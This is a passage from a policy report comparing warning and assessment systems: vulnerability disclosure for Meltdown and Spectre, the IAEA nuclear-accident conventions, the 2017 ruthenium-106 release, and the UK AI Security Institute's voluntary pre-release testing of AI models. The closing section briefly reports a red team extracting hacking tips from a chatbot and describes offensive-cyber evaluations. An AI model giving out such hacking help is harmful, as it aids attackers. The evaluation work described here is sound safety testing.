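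By then the patches were revealing the secret flaw, as may have happened again with Log4j in 2021. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018) reports that experts noticed operating system developers preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw. According to Microsoft's account, covered by SC Magazine, a public comment by an engineer at the chipmaker AMD gave a further clue, and someone then produced a working attack. Google published the details on 3 January, six days early, after the technology site The Register wrote about the patches.

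The first signal and the first shared report both came no later than 1 June 2017. The first agreed judgement is harder to date. Intel finished confirming the flaws in July, and the companies must have shared some view of their seriousness to agree on a longer embargo. US-CERT, the emergency team of the Department of Homeland Security, was the first public body to state a judgement, in an alert issued around 4 January 2018. That was 217 days after the first shared report but only a day after US-CERT learned of the flaws.

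### What CERT/CC and the government knew

Intel (2018) told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that US-CERT and CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the public disclosure on 3 January. SecurityWeek found that none of the seven companies that answered the committee's questions (Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft) had told either team beforehand. Manion confirmed that CERT/CC played no part in the coordination before the announcement.

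Another part of the US government may have been told before 3 January. At the Senate hearing of 11 July 2018, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that IBM was the only company that had reported contacting the government before that date, according to MeriTalk (2018). If Intel was right about US-CERT, IBM's message didn't reach the team that warns the public. MeriTalk also reported that Arm had told the government in advance, but Kim's written testimony shows that it did so only for a later variant of Spectre, which became public in May 2018.

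CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* (2018) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Intel gave early notice to companies including China's Alibaba and Lenovo. Thune said his committee had confirmed that Huawei also found out before the public.

Most of the six parts existed before June 2017. Project Zero and the universities provided sensing, the vendor teams and CERT/CC had experienced staff, and the CVE catalogue and the CVSS severity scale were in daily use. But no terms gave a public body access to a flaw that a company had not yet published, and CERT/CC could convene vendors only if someone brought it the case. In August 2017, two months into the embargo, CERT/CC published a guide to coordinated disclosure. Intel later cited the guide among the standards it had followed, but the companies that knew of the flaws had not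 told the team that wrote it, so CERT/CC's thirty years of experience contributed nothing. AI developers similarly control who may test their models before release.

When CERT/CC did learn of the flaws, it first published a notice advising people to replace their processors, but soon changed the advice to installing updates. Analysts with even a few days' warning would probably have avoided that mistake.

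It is less clear how much harm the exclusion did. Manion himself called the process "reasonably successful", since rivals had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once. He also thought public attention had arguably exceeded the actual risk. The flaws' scores on CVSS, the common severity scale, support that view. Each of the three original variants scored 5.6 out of 10, well below Log4Shell's 10.0, mainly because an attacker must already be running code on the target machine. But CVSS scores don't measure how many machines a flaw affects, and these flaws affected nearly all of them.

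### Testing the companies' reasons

Intel argued that telling more people would have raised the risk of a leak. Manion replied that he knew of no leaks from US-CERT or its partner teams, and of only a few from organisations that CERT/CC had notified in tens of thousands of cases. He was defending his own institution, and leaks are often hard to trace. Still, several competing chipmakers and their customers in China already knew, so telling a handful of analysts at CERT/CC would have added little risk. It would be more reasonable to worry about what a government might do with the information, because the US National Security Agency collects flaws for its own use and a company can't easily check that a warning stays with the defenders.

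The number of parties made coordination difficult. Governments are both customers and regulators, and a company that tells the US government early must decide what to tell others. Microsoft's programme for trusted governments gave five days' notice, which would have been useless here because the flaws became public six days ahead of schedule. CERT/CC could not easily have run the whole process either. Writing on its behalf in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Tyzenhaus (2018) acknowledged that having one coordinator contact each vendor separately "does not scale". But Microsoft told Congress that the companies had needed to talk directly, through conference calls, group meetings and private mailing lists. CERT/CC could have joined those calls without running them.

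Intel also argued that operators of power plants or hospitals couldn't have helped to develop a repair, so telling them early would have brought only risk. It judged that most industrial control systems faced little danger because they rarely run unfamiliar software. The operators probably couldn't have sped up the repair, but they had to decide whether to install it. Manion advised against installing the updates on safety-critical systems without significant testing. That advice would have been most useful on the first day, but CERT/CC spent the first days working out what the flaws were. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that wasn't told early, informed its customers on 3 January that the embargo had limited its ability to understand the impact.

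The faulty updates are weaker evidence for telling more people about the flaws before the announcement than the companies' critics sometimes suggest. Intel's microcode made some machines unstable, a Windows update stopped some computers with AMD chips from starting, and another let any user of Windows 7 read protected memory and take over the machine. Manion attributed these failures to technical complexity and, in some cases, to a lack of lead time. But Intel and Microsoft had known of the flaws well before the announcement, so earlier notice alone wouldn't have prevented the failures, though testing on more kinds of machine might have.

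Intel also said it saw no need to tell the authorities because hackers hadn't exploited the flaws, according to a Reuters report in The Gazette. But Kim testified that Arm had no way of detecting whether anyone had exploited them. Intel could say only that it had seen no sign of attacks, which is weak evidence because such attacks leave little trace.

Responsibility was also divided. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that it had left the decision about informing governments to the chipmakers, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but it had not done so when the news broke. Each company could give a plausible reason for leaving the briefing to someone else or to a later date, and no outside body could overrule them.

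### What changed afterwards

Disclosure practices improved within months. Thune said that several companies had told the government about the next variants more than a month before they were made public. Arm sent its chief architect from Cambridge to brief the Department of Homeland Security, and it gave affected customers that build chips from its finished designs about a month's notice. It also set up a public web page where researchers can report flaws, arguably late for a company whose designs are in most phones. The companies made these changes voluntarily, while Congress was watching closely.

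On 17 July 2018 Thune and his House counterpart, Greg Walden, pressed CERT/CC to improve its guidance. Guidance wasn't the main thing missing, since FIRST, the association of response teams, had published guidelines for disclosure among many vendors in June 2017, the same month in which Intel learned of the flaws. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) updated them with help from the US Department of Commerce. They advise companies to build relationships in advance, to use coordinators when appropriate and to react quickly if details become public early. CERT/CC's own remedy was a private shared space where a newly invited vendor could immediately read the earlier discussion, and its VINCE platform now works much like this. These measures still depend on a company choosing to invite the coordinator.

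The European Union made some reporting compulsory through the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The 24-hour and 72-hour limits also apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, but the final report for these is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. Manufacturers report to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time, and the national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other affected countries.

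The Act's trigger is narrower than that of China's two-day rule, which applies whether or not anyone is exploiting the flaw. The narrower rule is well justified because a government store of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for spies. In 2023 dozens of security experts signed an open letter objecting to the EU's 24-hour deadline partly on those grounds, even though the deadline covered only flaws already being exploited. But the Act would not have required Intel to report Meltdown or Spectre in June 2017, because no one had evidence of an attack. It allows companies to report such flaws voluntarily, as they already could in 2017.

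## The IAEA and national nuclear emergency centres

In 1986, after the Soviet Union had kept the explosion at Chernobyl secret for nearly three days, governments accepted a duty to report nuclear accidents. That duty applies at an earlier stage than the EU's rule for software flaws, which companies must report only once attackers are using them.

### Chernobyl, as seen from Sweden

At 1:23 am on Saturday 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded. On Monday morning, a worker with contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Forsmark's managers first suspected their own reactors, but within hours other Swedish stations also reported contamination, which made a local leak very unlikely. The mixture of radioactive substances suggested a damaged reactor, and the winds of the previous days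 suggested that the contamination had come from the south-east. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow, where officials at first denied knowing of any accident. At 9 pm Moscow time that day, Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences.

The Nordic countries had been sampling the air for decades. In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues date Europe's monitoring networks to the early 1960s, when fallout from weapons tests was the main worry. Monitoring equipment and experienced staff were therefore in place, but there was no agreement on access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, had published guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, but they were voluntary.

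The operators at Chernobyl had the first signal on 26 April 1986, and the first shared report was the Soviet announcement on 28 April. The first agreed judgement probably came on 6 May, when experts called together in Copenhagen by WHO's European office gave a common view of the risk outside the Soviet Union. That was ten days after the first signal, within the fourteen-day cutoff, but the experts could say little about the reactor itself. A Soviet delegation explained what had happened to the reactor at a meeting in Vienna in late August.

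### What the two conventions oblige states to do

The IAEA's member states adopted two treaties on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* entered into force on 27 October (IAEA, 1986). By 2020 it had 127 parties, and the second treaty, on assistance, had 122 (IAEA, 2020).

The Early Notification Convention (United Nations, 1986) applies when an accident releases, or will probably release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another state. The state concerned must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, along with information other countries need to limit the harm, such as the probable cause, the quantity and make-up of the release, the weather, monitoring results and any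 protective measures taken. Each party names a contact point that is staffed at all hours.

Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state that receives a request for help must promptly decide whether it can help and tell the country that asked, but it doesn't have to help. Parties are also supposed to tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could offer. The requesting state normally directs the work on its own territory.

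Both treaties rely on the account of the state where the accident happened. That state decides whether a release is large enough to matter abroad, and neither treaty gives anyone the right to go and check. A government that wants to hide an accident can therefore break the first treaty by denying that it happened. The treaties were still a big improvement on 1985, because a government that had merely been slow or embarrassed now knew whom to call and what to tell them.

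### The centre in Vienna and its register of teams

The IAEA has handled emergencies since 1986, and it set up its Incident and Emergency Centre in 2005 in response to the growing use of nuclear technology and worries about malicious use, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Centre*. The centre is small, with 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby, according to Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*, though advocates of an international body for AI often cite the IAEA as a model.

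The centre mainly helps people reach one another. It keeps a list of emergency contact points, described in the IAEA's *Notification and reporting*, and runs a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). National officers can fill in a standard accident form there, and the site alerts the centre. They can also use the site to ask for help, according to an IAEA fact sheet. By the IAEA's count, more than 1,500 people from 173 member states and 21 international organisations now use the centre's systems. A companion system, IRMIS, displays radiation readings that countries supply. States rate events on a common scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident). The country where the event happened chooses the rating.

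According to the IAEA's annual report for 2019, the centre recorded 3,065 events and sent 22 assistance missions from 2005 to 2019. It learned of the events from national authorities, the news or earthquake alerts, and few were serious. The count is a poor measure of strain on the centre, since the lowest yearly total, 105, came in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident.

The teams for such missions come from the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), a register in which states list the experts and equipment they might lend. Gulf Today (2024) dates RANET to 2000 and reports that 43 countries had registered by March 2024, about a quarter of the IAEA's members. The register became operational later, since the IAEA's announcement of the first four pledges, from Finland, Mexico, Sri Lanka and the United States, quotes the head of a centre created in 2005. The United Arab Emirates, for example,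 offers radiation surveys, laboratory analysis, medical care and advice on reactors, and two of the organisations behind its entry are hospitals.

After a request, the centre gives initial advice and may send a fact-finding mission, which recommends whether RANET teams should follow. Some teams work from their own countries, for instance by analysing samples or running models. According to the IAEA's fact sheet, registering doesn't oblige a state to provide assistance. The register saves the day or two it would take to find out who has an aircraft fitted with radiation detectors, but governments still have to approve each deployment.

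The IAEA also coordinates a standing network of laboratories that measure environmental radioactivity. The network had 203 members in 90 countries in March 2026, according to the IAEA's *Analytical Laboratories for the Measurement of Environmental Radioactivity (ALMERA) Network* (2026). Officials responsible for the two conventions have met regularly since 2000, and the number of countries attending grew from 58 to 96 by 2020, according to the IAEA's *EPR Insights* (2020).

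### Exercises, and the country that agrees to host

The centre runs exercises called ConvEx to practise carrying out the conventions. The simpler ones test whether contact points respond, or cover a single task. In one of these, IAEA staff and teams from eight countries measured radiation from the air and by road around the Cernavodă nuclear plant in Romania after a simulated radioactive release.

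The full-scale version, ConvEx-3, takes place every three to five years. The latest ran for 36 hours on 24 and 25 June 2025 and simulated a severe accident at Cernavodă. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). An IAEA brochure lists 83 countries and 11 organisations for the exercise before last, in 2017, so participation isn't growing.

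Romania coordinated protective measures with its neighbours Bulgaria and Moldova. Teams from seven countries, including Canada, France and the United States, measured radiation from the air and the ground under RANET. The organisers added a cyberattack, a physical security threat and a social media simulator. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) practised surveying what governments far from the accident were telling their citizens, which was useful to rehearse because conflicting national advice had caused confusion in 2011.

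On the final day the IAEA drew only general conclusions, stressing timely sharing of information, accurate assessment and effective public communication, and promised a fuller report for a conference in Riyadh that December. A more basic limit is that every host volunteers. Romania, Hungary, Morocco, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates all chose to let other countries watch them handle a simulated accident, so these exercises could not show what happens when the country where an accident occurs denies that anything is wrong.

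### From plant to dose map

A national emergency centre has to advise people near a damaged reactor before monitors record high doses, because by then those people will already have received them.

1. Engineers establish the state of the plant. France's radiation institute, the Institut de Radioprotection et de Sûreté Nucléaire (IRSN), looked at three barriers: the metal tubes around the fuel, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. For each one, its engineers diagnosed the present condition and forecast the next hours.
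2. They estimate the release, known as the source term. This is roughly the radioactive content of the reactor core, multiplied by the share that leaves the fuel and by the share of that which escapes from the building. The timing and height of the release matter too.
3. A computer model carries the release along the forecast winds, spreads it out and lets rain wash some of it to the ground.
4. The centre converts concentrations in air and on the ground into doses, draws them on a map and compares them with fixed thresholds. In France the thresholds are 10 millisieverts for sheltering indoors and 50 for evacuation. (People receive about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources.)

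In the United States, the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center (NARAC) at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California handles the last two steps. Many European centres use the JRODOS system. The IAEA's centre has its own software for judging the state of a reactor (Baciu, 2022).

Estimated doses rise in proportion to the estimated release, so if the release estimate is ten times too high, every dose on the map will be too. Errors in the wind forecast are worse in one respect, because officials then warn the wrong towns. Estimating the release is the first step, and in a bad accident it is often the weakest, because the plant may have lost the instruments that engineers need. If nobody knows where the release happened, analysts can run the calculation backwards, from measurements to source, as European laboratories did in 2017.

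### Fukushima and the limits of the mandate

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. Japan notified the IAEA on the day of the earthquake. The centre in Vienna had specialists who could assess the accident, but its role then was to pass on information that the affected country had supplied and confirmed. It could publish Japan's figures for pressures, temperatures and radiation, but it needed Japan's confirmation before saying how serious it thought the accident was or what might happen next. When Japan provisionally rated the accident at level 4, the IAEA relayed that rating. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for faster and more detailed information and flew to Tokyo within a week.

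National authorities elsewhere were free to publish their own assessments and advice. France's nuclear safety authority said within four days that the accident looked more like level 6. On 16 March the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised Americans to stay 50 miles (80 kilometres) away, while Japan was evacuating people within 20 kilometres. Britain's chief scientific adviser told British residents in Tokyo that even a reasonable worst case wouldn't justify leaving the city.

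Assessments from outside Japan varied in accuracy. France's estimate was much closer than Japan's official rating at the time, which Japan raised to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. But the chairman of the US commission wrongly told Congress that the spent fuel pool at reactor 4 had lost its water. The first signal and first shared report both came on the first day. If the level 7 rating counts as the first agreed judgement, it came 32 days later. All six parts existed on paper, but nobody outside Japan had agreed access to the plant, and the IAEA had no authority to make a judgement.

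That September the IAEA's member states endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that gave the agency the job of analysing the information available in an emergency and forecasting possible scenarios for states and the public. The agency calls this role "assessment and prognosis", and its centre now lists it along with notification, public information, assistance and coordination between organisations. The plan did not change the treaties, so the agency's analysis still depends largely on what the accident state tells it. In 2020 the IAEA was still encouraging countries to name someone to supply readings to IRMIS.

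### Ruthenium-106 and the Ring of Five

The agency's new role faced a harder test in 2017, when it had to assess a large release and no state admitted to an accident. On Monday 2 October a laboratory in Italy told a group of colleagues abroad that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air of Milan. This radioactive metal forms in nuclear fuel, and nobody had detected it in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl. Laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway also reported finding it that day. They had all been changing their weekly air filters, as most European stations do on Mondays.

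The group was the Ring of Five, which laboratories in Sweden, West Germany, Finland, Norway and Denmark founded in the mid-1980s. It has kept its name, though it now has members in 22 countries. It is an arrangement between scientists, with no treaty. *The European Trace Survey Stations Network for Monitoring Airborne Radioactivity* (Masson, 2014) called it an "informal club", and the International Union of Radioecology's page *Task Groups* describes it as "fairly dormant most of the time". Its members had exchanged data in 1998, when a steelworks in southern Spain melted a radioactive source by mistake, and they were the first to detect the Fukushima plume in Europe. In January 2017 they had exchanged information about traces of radioactive iodine.

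Such habits matter because a single measurement is ambiguous. Milan's reading might have come from a hospital or factory near the city, but reports from four countries within a day ruled that out. The first readings were in the thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre of air (a becquerel is one atomic decay per second), well above the laboratories' usual detection limits of 0.1 to 10 millionths.

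National authorities in Switzerland, Austria and Norway published notices within two days. On 7 October the IAEA asked all 43 of its European member states for data and possible sources. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* describes this as a formal request, meant to let the agency analyse the measurements and, if needed, recommend action to protect people. Every state replied, and none declared an accident. On 9 October the authorities of Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk, Russian regions in the Urals, ruled out a release from their territory.

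### Working back to the Urals

IRSN published its first estimate of the origin the same day, a week after the alert from Milan. IRSN's *Detection of ruthenium 106 in the air* (2017) traced the contaminated air to the southern Urals. It also ruled out a reactor accident, because a damaged reactor releases many radioactive substances and the filters held almost nothing unusual except ruthenium.

A month later, IRSN had 368 results from 28 countries and weather data from the French forecasting service, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Its modellers simulated a release from each point on a grid of the map and calculated what share of the simulated values lay within a factor of two of the real measurements (IRSN, 2017). The points with the highest share lay between the Volga and the Urals. In *Detection of Ruthenium-106 in France and in Europe* (2017), IRSN estimated that 100 to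 300 terabecquerels (trillions of becquerels) had been released in the last week of September, but warned that the data couldn't identify the exact site.

Romania had the most useful measurements. Several dozen stations there collected each sample over about ten hours, while filters in other countries ran for a week. Masson and colleagues used the Romanian samples to follow the plume from east to west between 29 September and 1 October. The plume covered about 600 kilometres of the country at nearly the same time, so it must have come a long way and spread out. The highest reading in Europe, 176 thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre, came from Zimnicea on the Danube on 30 September, and from that figure alone a release in Romania would have been a natural guess.

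| Station | Sampling period, 2017 | Ruthenium-106 (thousandths of a becquerel per m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Argayash, Russia | 26 September–1 October | 46 |
| Zimnicea, Romania | 30 September | 176 |
| Prague, Czech Republic | 1–2 October | 58 |
| Vienna, Austria | 2–3 October | 42 |
| Stockholm, Sweden | 1–3 October | 15 |
| Nice, France | 2–9 October | 0.05 |

The reading at Argayash looks surprisingly low for a place less than 20 kilometres from Mayak, a large complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. The filter ran for five days, so the reading probably averaged a brief plume with clean air. The station may also not have been directly downwind. When Masson and colleagues converted all the readings to a common seven-day period, Romania no longer stood out from the rest.

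Traces of a second isotope, ruthenium-103, showed how old the material was. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of 39.3 days and ruthenium-106 one of 371.8 days, so the ratio of the first to the second halves about every 44 days. Filters at about 15 locations showed 2.7 becquerels of ruthenium-103 for every 10,000 of ruthenium-106. From this ratio, Masson and colleagues calculated that the fuel had left a reactor roughly 530 to 590 days earlier. IRSN (2018) similarly concluded that the best explanation was an operation on spent fuel that had cooled for about two years, an unusually short time compared with the minimum of four years at French plants.

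Russian officials suggested in December that a satellite with a ruthenium battery had burned up on re-entry. The IAEA found that no such satellite had come down. The filter readings are also evidence against this explanation, because burning debris would have left more ruthenium at high altitude. The reading on the Sonnblick, an Austrian mountain 3,105 metres high, was 0.17, compared with 4.90 down in Klagenfurt at about the same time.

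The case for Mayak itself is strong but circumstantial. *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*, written by IRSN's modellers, found that Mayak fitted the observations best of the nuclear plants in the southern Urals, with a release of about 250 terabecquerels, mostly on 26 September. In the reconstruction, 72 per cent of the simulated values came within a factor of five of the measurements, which is a loose fit by most standards but normal for a plume that crossed a continent. A separate American model traced air that reached Zimnicea on 30 September back to near Mayak four or five days earlier, but only along two of the paths calculated for that day. A French campaign group took eight soil samples around Mayak, none closer than 16 kilometres, and found clear contamination in only one.

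*Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) found that the stable ruthenium on the filters fitted civilian nuclear activity better than military activity. This is consistent with the 2019 paper's suggestion that technicians were trying to make a powerful radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy, which would have required unusually fresh fuel. Mayak denied that it was the source, and no state has officially contradicted that denial. Mayak is still by far the most likely source, because very few other sites could have released so much of this one element.

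### A worked dose, near and far

The release did no harm in Europe. At the peak in Zimnicea, a cubic metre of air produced about one decay every six seconds. An adult who breathed that air for a whole day would have received about 0.26 millionths of a sievert, less than a twentieth of the daily dose from natural background radiation.

People close to the source are another matter, and the four-step calculation gives an idea of the dose they might have received. The release is 250 terabecquerels, or $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ becquerels. Suppose that it happened near the ground, in cloudy weather with a steady wind of 5 metres per second. A standard textbook formula then gives a dilution factor of about $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ seconds per cubic metre at 5 kilometres directly downwind. An adult doing light work breathes about $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$ cubic metres a second, and each becquerel of poorly soluble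 ruthenium-106 that they inhale delivers about $6.6 \times 10^{-8}$ sieverts. Multiplying these together gives

$$2.5 \times 10^{14} \times 1.9 \times 10^{-6} \times 3.3 \times 10^{-4} \times 6.6 \times 10^{-8} \approx 0.010 \text{ sieverts}$$

or 10 millisieverts, the French threshold for sheltering. At 2 kilometres the same sum gives about 40, close to the threshold for evacuation. IRSN reached a similar view with much better models. Firstpost reported its conclusion that an accident of this size in France would have required people within a few kilometres to shelter or leave. The dose would be several times lower if the ruthenium left through a tall chimney, and it would fall on different people if the wind turned.

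Nobody outside Russia knows whether anyone near the source took shelter. On 21 November Russia's weather service confirmed ruthenium in the southern Urals, and the press widely repeated its statement that the level at Argayash had exceeded background by 986 times. That figure means very little, because the normal level of ruthenium-106 in air is practically zero. The 46 thousandths of a becquerel measured there would give only a small dose by any standard, but the sample doesn't rule out a narrow, much stronger plume nearby.

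### Which judgement came quickly

The first signal and first shared report both date from 2 October 2017, unless Russian laboratories had noticed ruthenium on their own filters earlier. The date of an agreed judgement depends on the question. National authorities agreed within days that Europeans were in no danger, and one institute named the region of origin after seven days. On 23 November, 52 days after the alert, the IAEA could tell a press conference only that no state had reported a source. A commission that Russia's Nuclear Safety Institute had set up with foreign experts met twice in early 2018 and found the data insufficient. The nearest thing to an agreed judgement on the origin came on 26 July 2019, when about 70 experts published the joint paper led by Masson. According to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, the paper drew on data from 176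 measuring stations in 29 countries.

Five of the six parts existed before the release, and the laboratories used the first very well. The missing part was agreed access, as it had been in Guangdong in 2002, because no one could inspect a plant in the Urals without Russia's consent. The need for consent also prevented a rating on the common scale, INES, which leaves ratings to the country concerned. The release therefore has no official rating, although it was almost 500 times larger than the one from an explosion at Russia's Tomsk-7 plant in 1993.

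The Ring of Five, an informal club, was quicker than the treaty system, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the latter. Members of the Ring could exchange rough numbers by email because errors had no consequences, whereas an IAEA statement naming Russia would have accused a member state. The club also relied on national monitoring stations for its data and on national institutes such as IRSN for modelling.

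Some data stayed harder to get. The organisation that monitors for nuclear tests detected ruthenium at its own stations as far away as Florida, Kuwait and Mongolia, but researchers have to request its readings and sign a confidentiality agreement to see them.

### Ukraine, and changes to the national centres

Russian troops occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine in March 2022. The IAEA has kept staff there since that September, so it can report on a plant under threat from its own observations, which is unusual. In June 2022 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the officials responsible for the two conventions that the treaties were the framework for the IAEA's help to Ukraine and were being tested as never before (IAEA, 2022). In February 2025 a drone struck the shelter over Chernobyl's ruined reactor, and the agency's team at the site could again report directly.

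The war has also led other countries to add sensors. *Development of a Regional Radionuclide Measurement Network in Eastern Europe* (Suarez, 2025) describes how an American national laboratory and the US National Nuclear Security Administration are working with partners on new stations. NERIS (2025), a European association for nuclear emergency preparedness, reported many requests for JRODOS and linked them to the geopolitical situation.

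Support for the national centres is less steady. In February 2025 the US government dismissed several hundred employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which also runs the country's nuclear emergency teams, and took most of them back within days. On 1 January 2025 the French government merged IRSN with the safety regulator, a plan IRSN's unions had fought for two years. The merger wasn't mainly a cut, and one body could well handle a French accident faster than two. But the experts may find it harder to publish a finding like the one of 9 October 2017 when their employer also has to deal with foreign regulators.

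### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA says its emergency centre stayed in permanent contact with Iran's regulator during the attacks on the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February 2026. In early March, Grossi told the agency's board that the centre was still trying to reach the regulator, "with no response so far", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA: Nuclear diplomacy is hard, but never impossible*. He said that neighbouring countries had recorded no rise in radiation and that the agency had "no indication" of damage to the nuclear installations.

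UNN's *IAEA confirms integrity of Iran's nuclear facilities* (2026) reported this as confirmation that the sites were intact, which goes well beyond what Grossi said. Monitors across a border can show that no large release has reached them, but not whether a building has lost its cooling or a small release has stayed inside the country. A plant can be hours from an accident while all their readings are normal.

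Contact had resumed by April. Iran notified the agency of a strike near its Bushehr nuclear power plant, the fourth such incident in a few weeks, according to 1news.az's *МАГАТЭ не зафиксировало повышение уровня радиации после удара близ АЭС «Бушер»*. Fragments killed a guard and damaged a building, but radiation levels stayed normal. Vestnik Kavkaza's *IAEA issues warning over risk of radiation accident at Bushehr NPP* (2026) reported Grossi's warning that further attacks could cause a severe accident with consequences beyond Iran. The agency had not been able to give a public prognosis of this kind in March 2011.

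After fighting resumed in July, Grossi said the agency hadn't directly observed or confirmed any attack on the Bushehr plant, according to Today.Az's *IAEA: Monitoring situation at Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Инспекторы МАГАТЭ посетили АЭС в Бушере* (2026) reported, citing Iran's foreign ministry, that IAEA inspectors visited Bushehr in early November.

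## The UK AI Security Institute and Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needs a company's consent to test an unreleased AI model, much as the IAEA needs a government's consent to inspect a damaged reactor. In April 2026 AISI had Anthropic's consent to test Claude Mythos Preview, a worrying new model, and published its assessment within a week of the model's announcement. In September Anthropic released a successor without letting AISI test it first.

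### An assessor inside a ministry

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that the pace of development surprised even them. Sunak announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

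The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The US government's testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

AISI recruits from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Staff below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000, and some turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there. The field is small, so assessors often have ties to the companies they assess. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a team at OpenAI. These ties probably make the work faster, as they may have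 in WHO's variant group, but they also make the verdicts a little less independent. Staff also leave. By October 2026 the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had gone, and by December the institute had a new chief executive, Henry de Zoete.

AISI is one organisation in a standing expert network that also includes the developers that lend it models, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the foreign institutes and independent testers that use its free testing software, Inspect.

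### Access by agreement

In October 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He said it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. He gave the same figure six months later (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so it is probably a rough count that officials seldom update.

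It isn't clear how much developers show the institute. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train and build the top models, while the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers unreleased versions of its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information and data on the filters that block dangerous requests. Both accounts may therefore be right, if AISI knows a good deal about a model's safeguards but little about its training.

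Developers get free testing in return. In spring 2026, AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. This arrangement resembles coordinated disclosure, except that outside researchers need the developer's permission to look for flaws before release. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

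### What the hacking tests measure

AISI has measured models' hacking skills since 2023, with two main kinds of test.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. AISI sorts these challenges into levels from beginner to expert. Each one tests one skill in isolation.

A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. The Last Ones imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a skilled person would need 20 hours to complete it. Another range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

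The model works within a limit on tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes. Models usually get further with a higher limit because they can work for longer. The limit for the ranges in April 2026 was 100 million tokens, and AISI expected that a higher one would have produced better results.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. It gave about 50 companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could use the model to strengthen their defences. Some critics dismissed the restriction as publicity, and outsiders without access to the model couldn't easily tell whether Anthropic was warning people or advertising.

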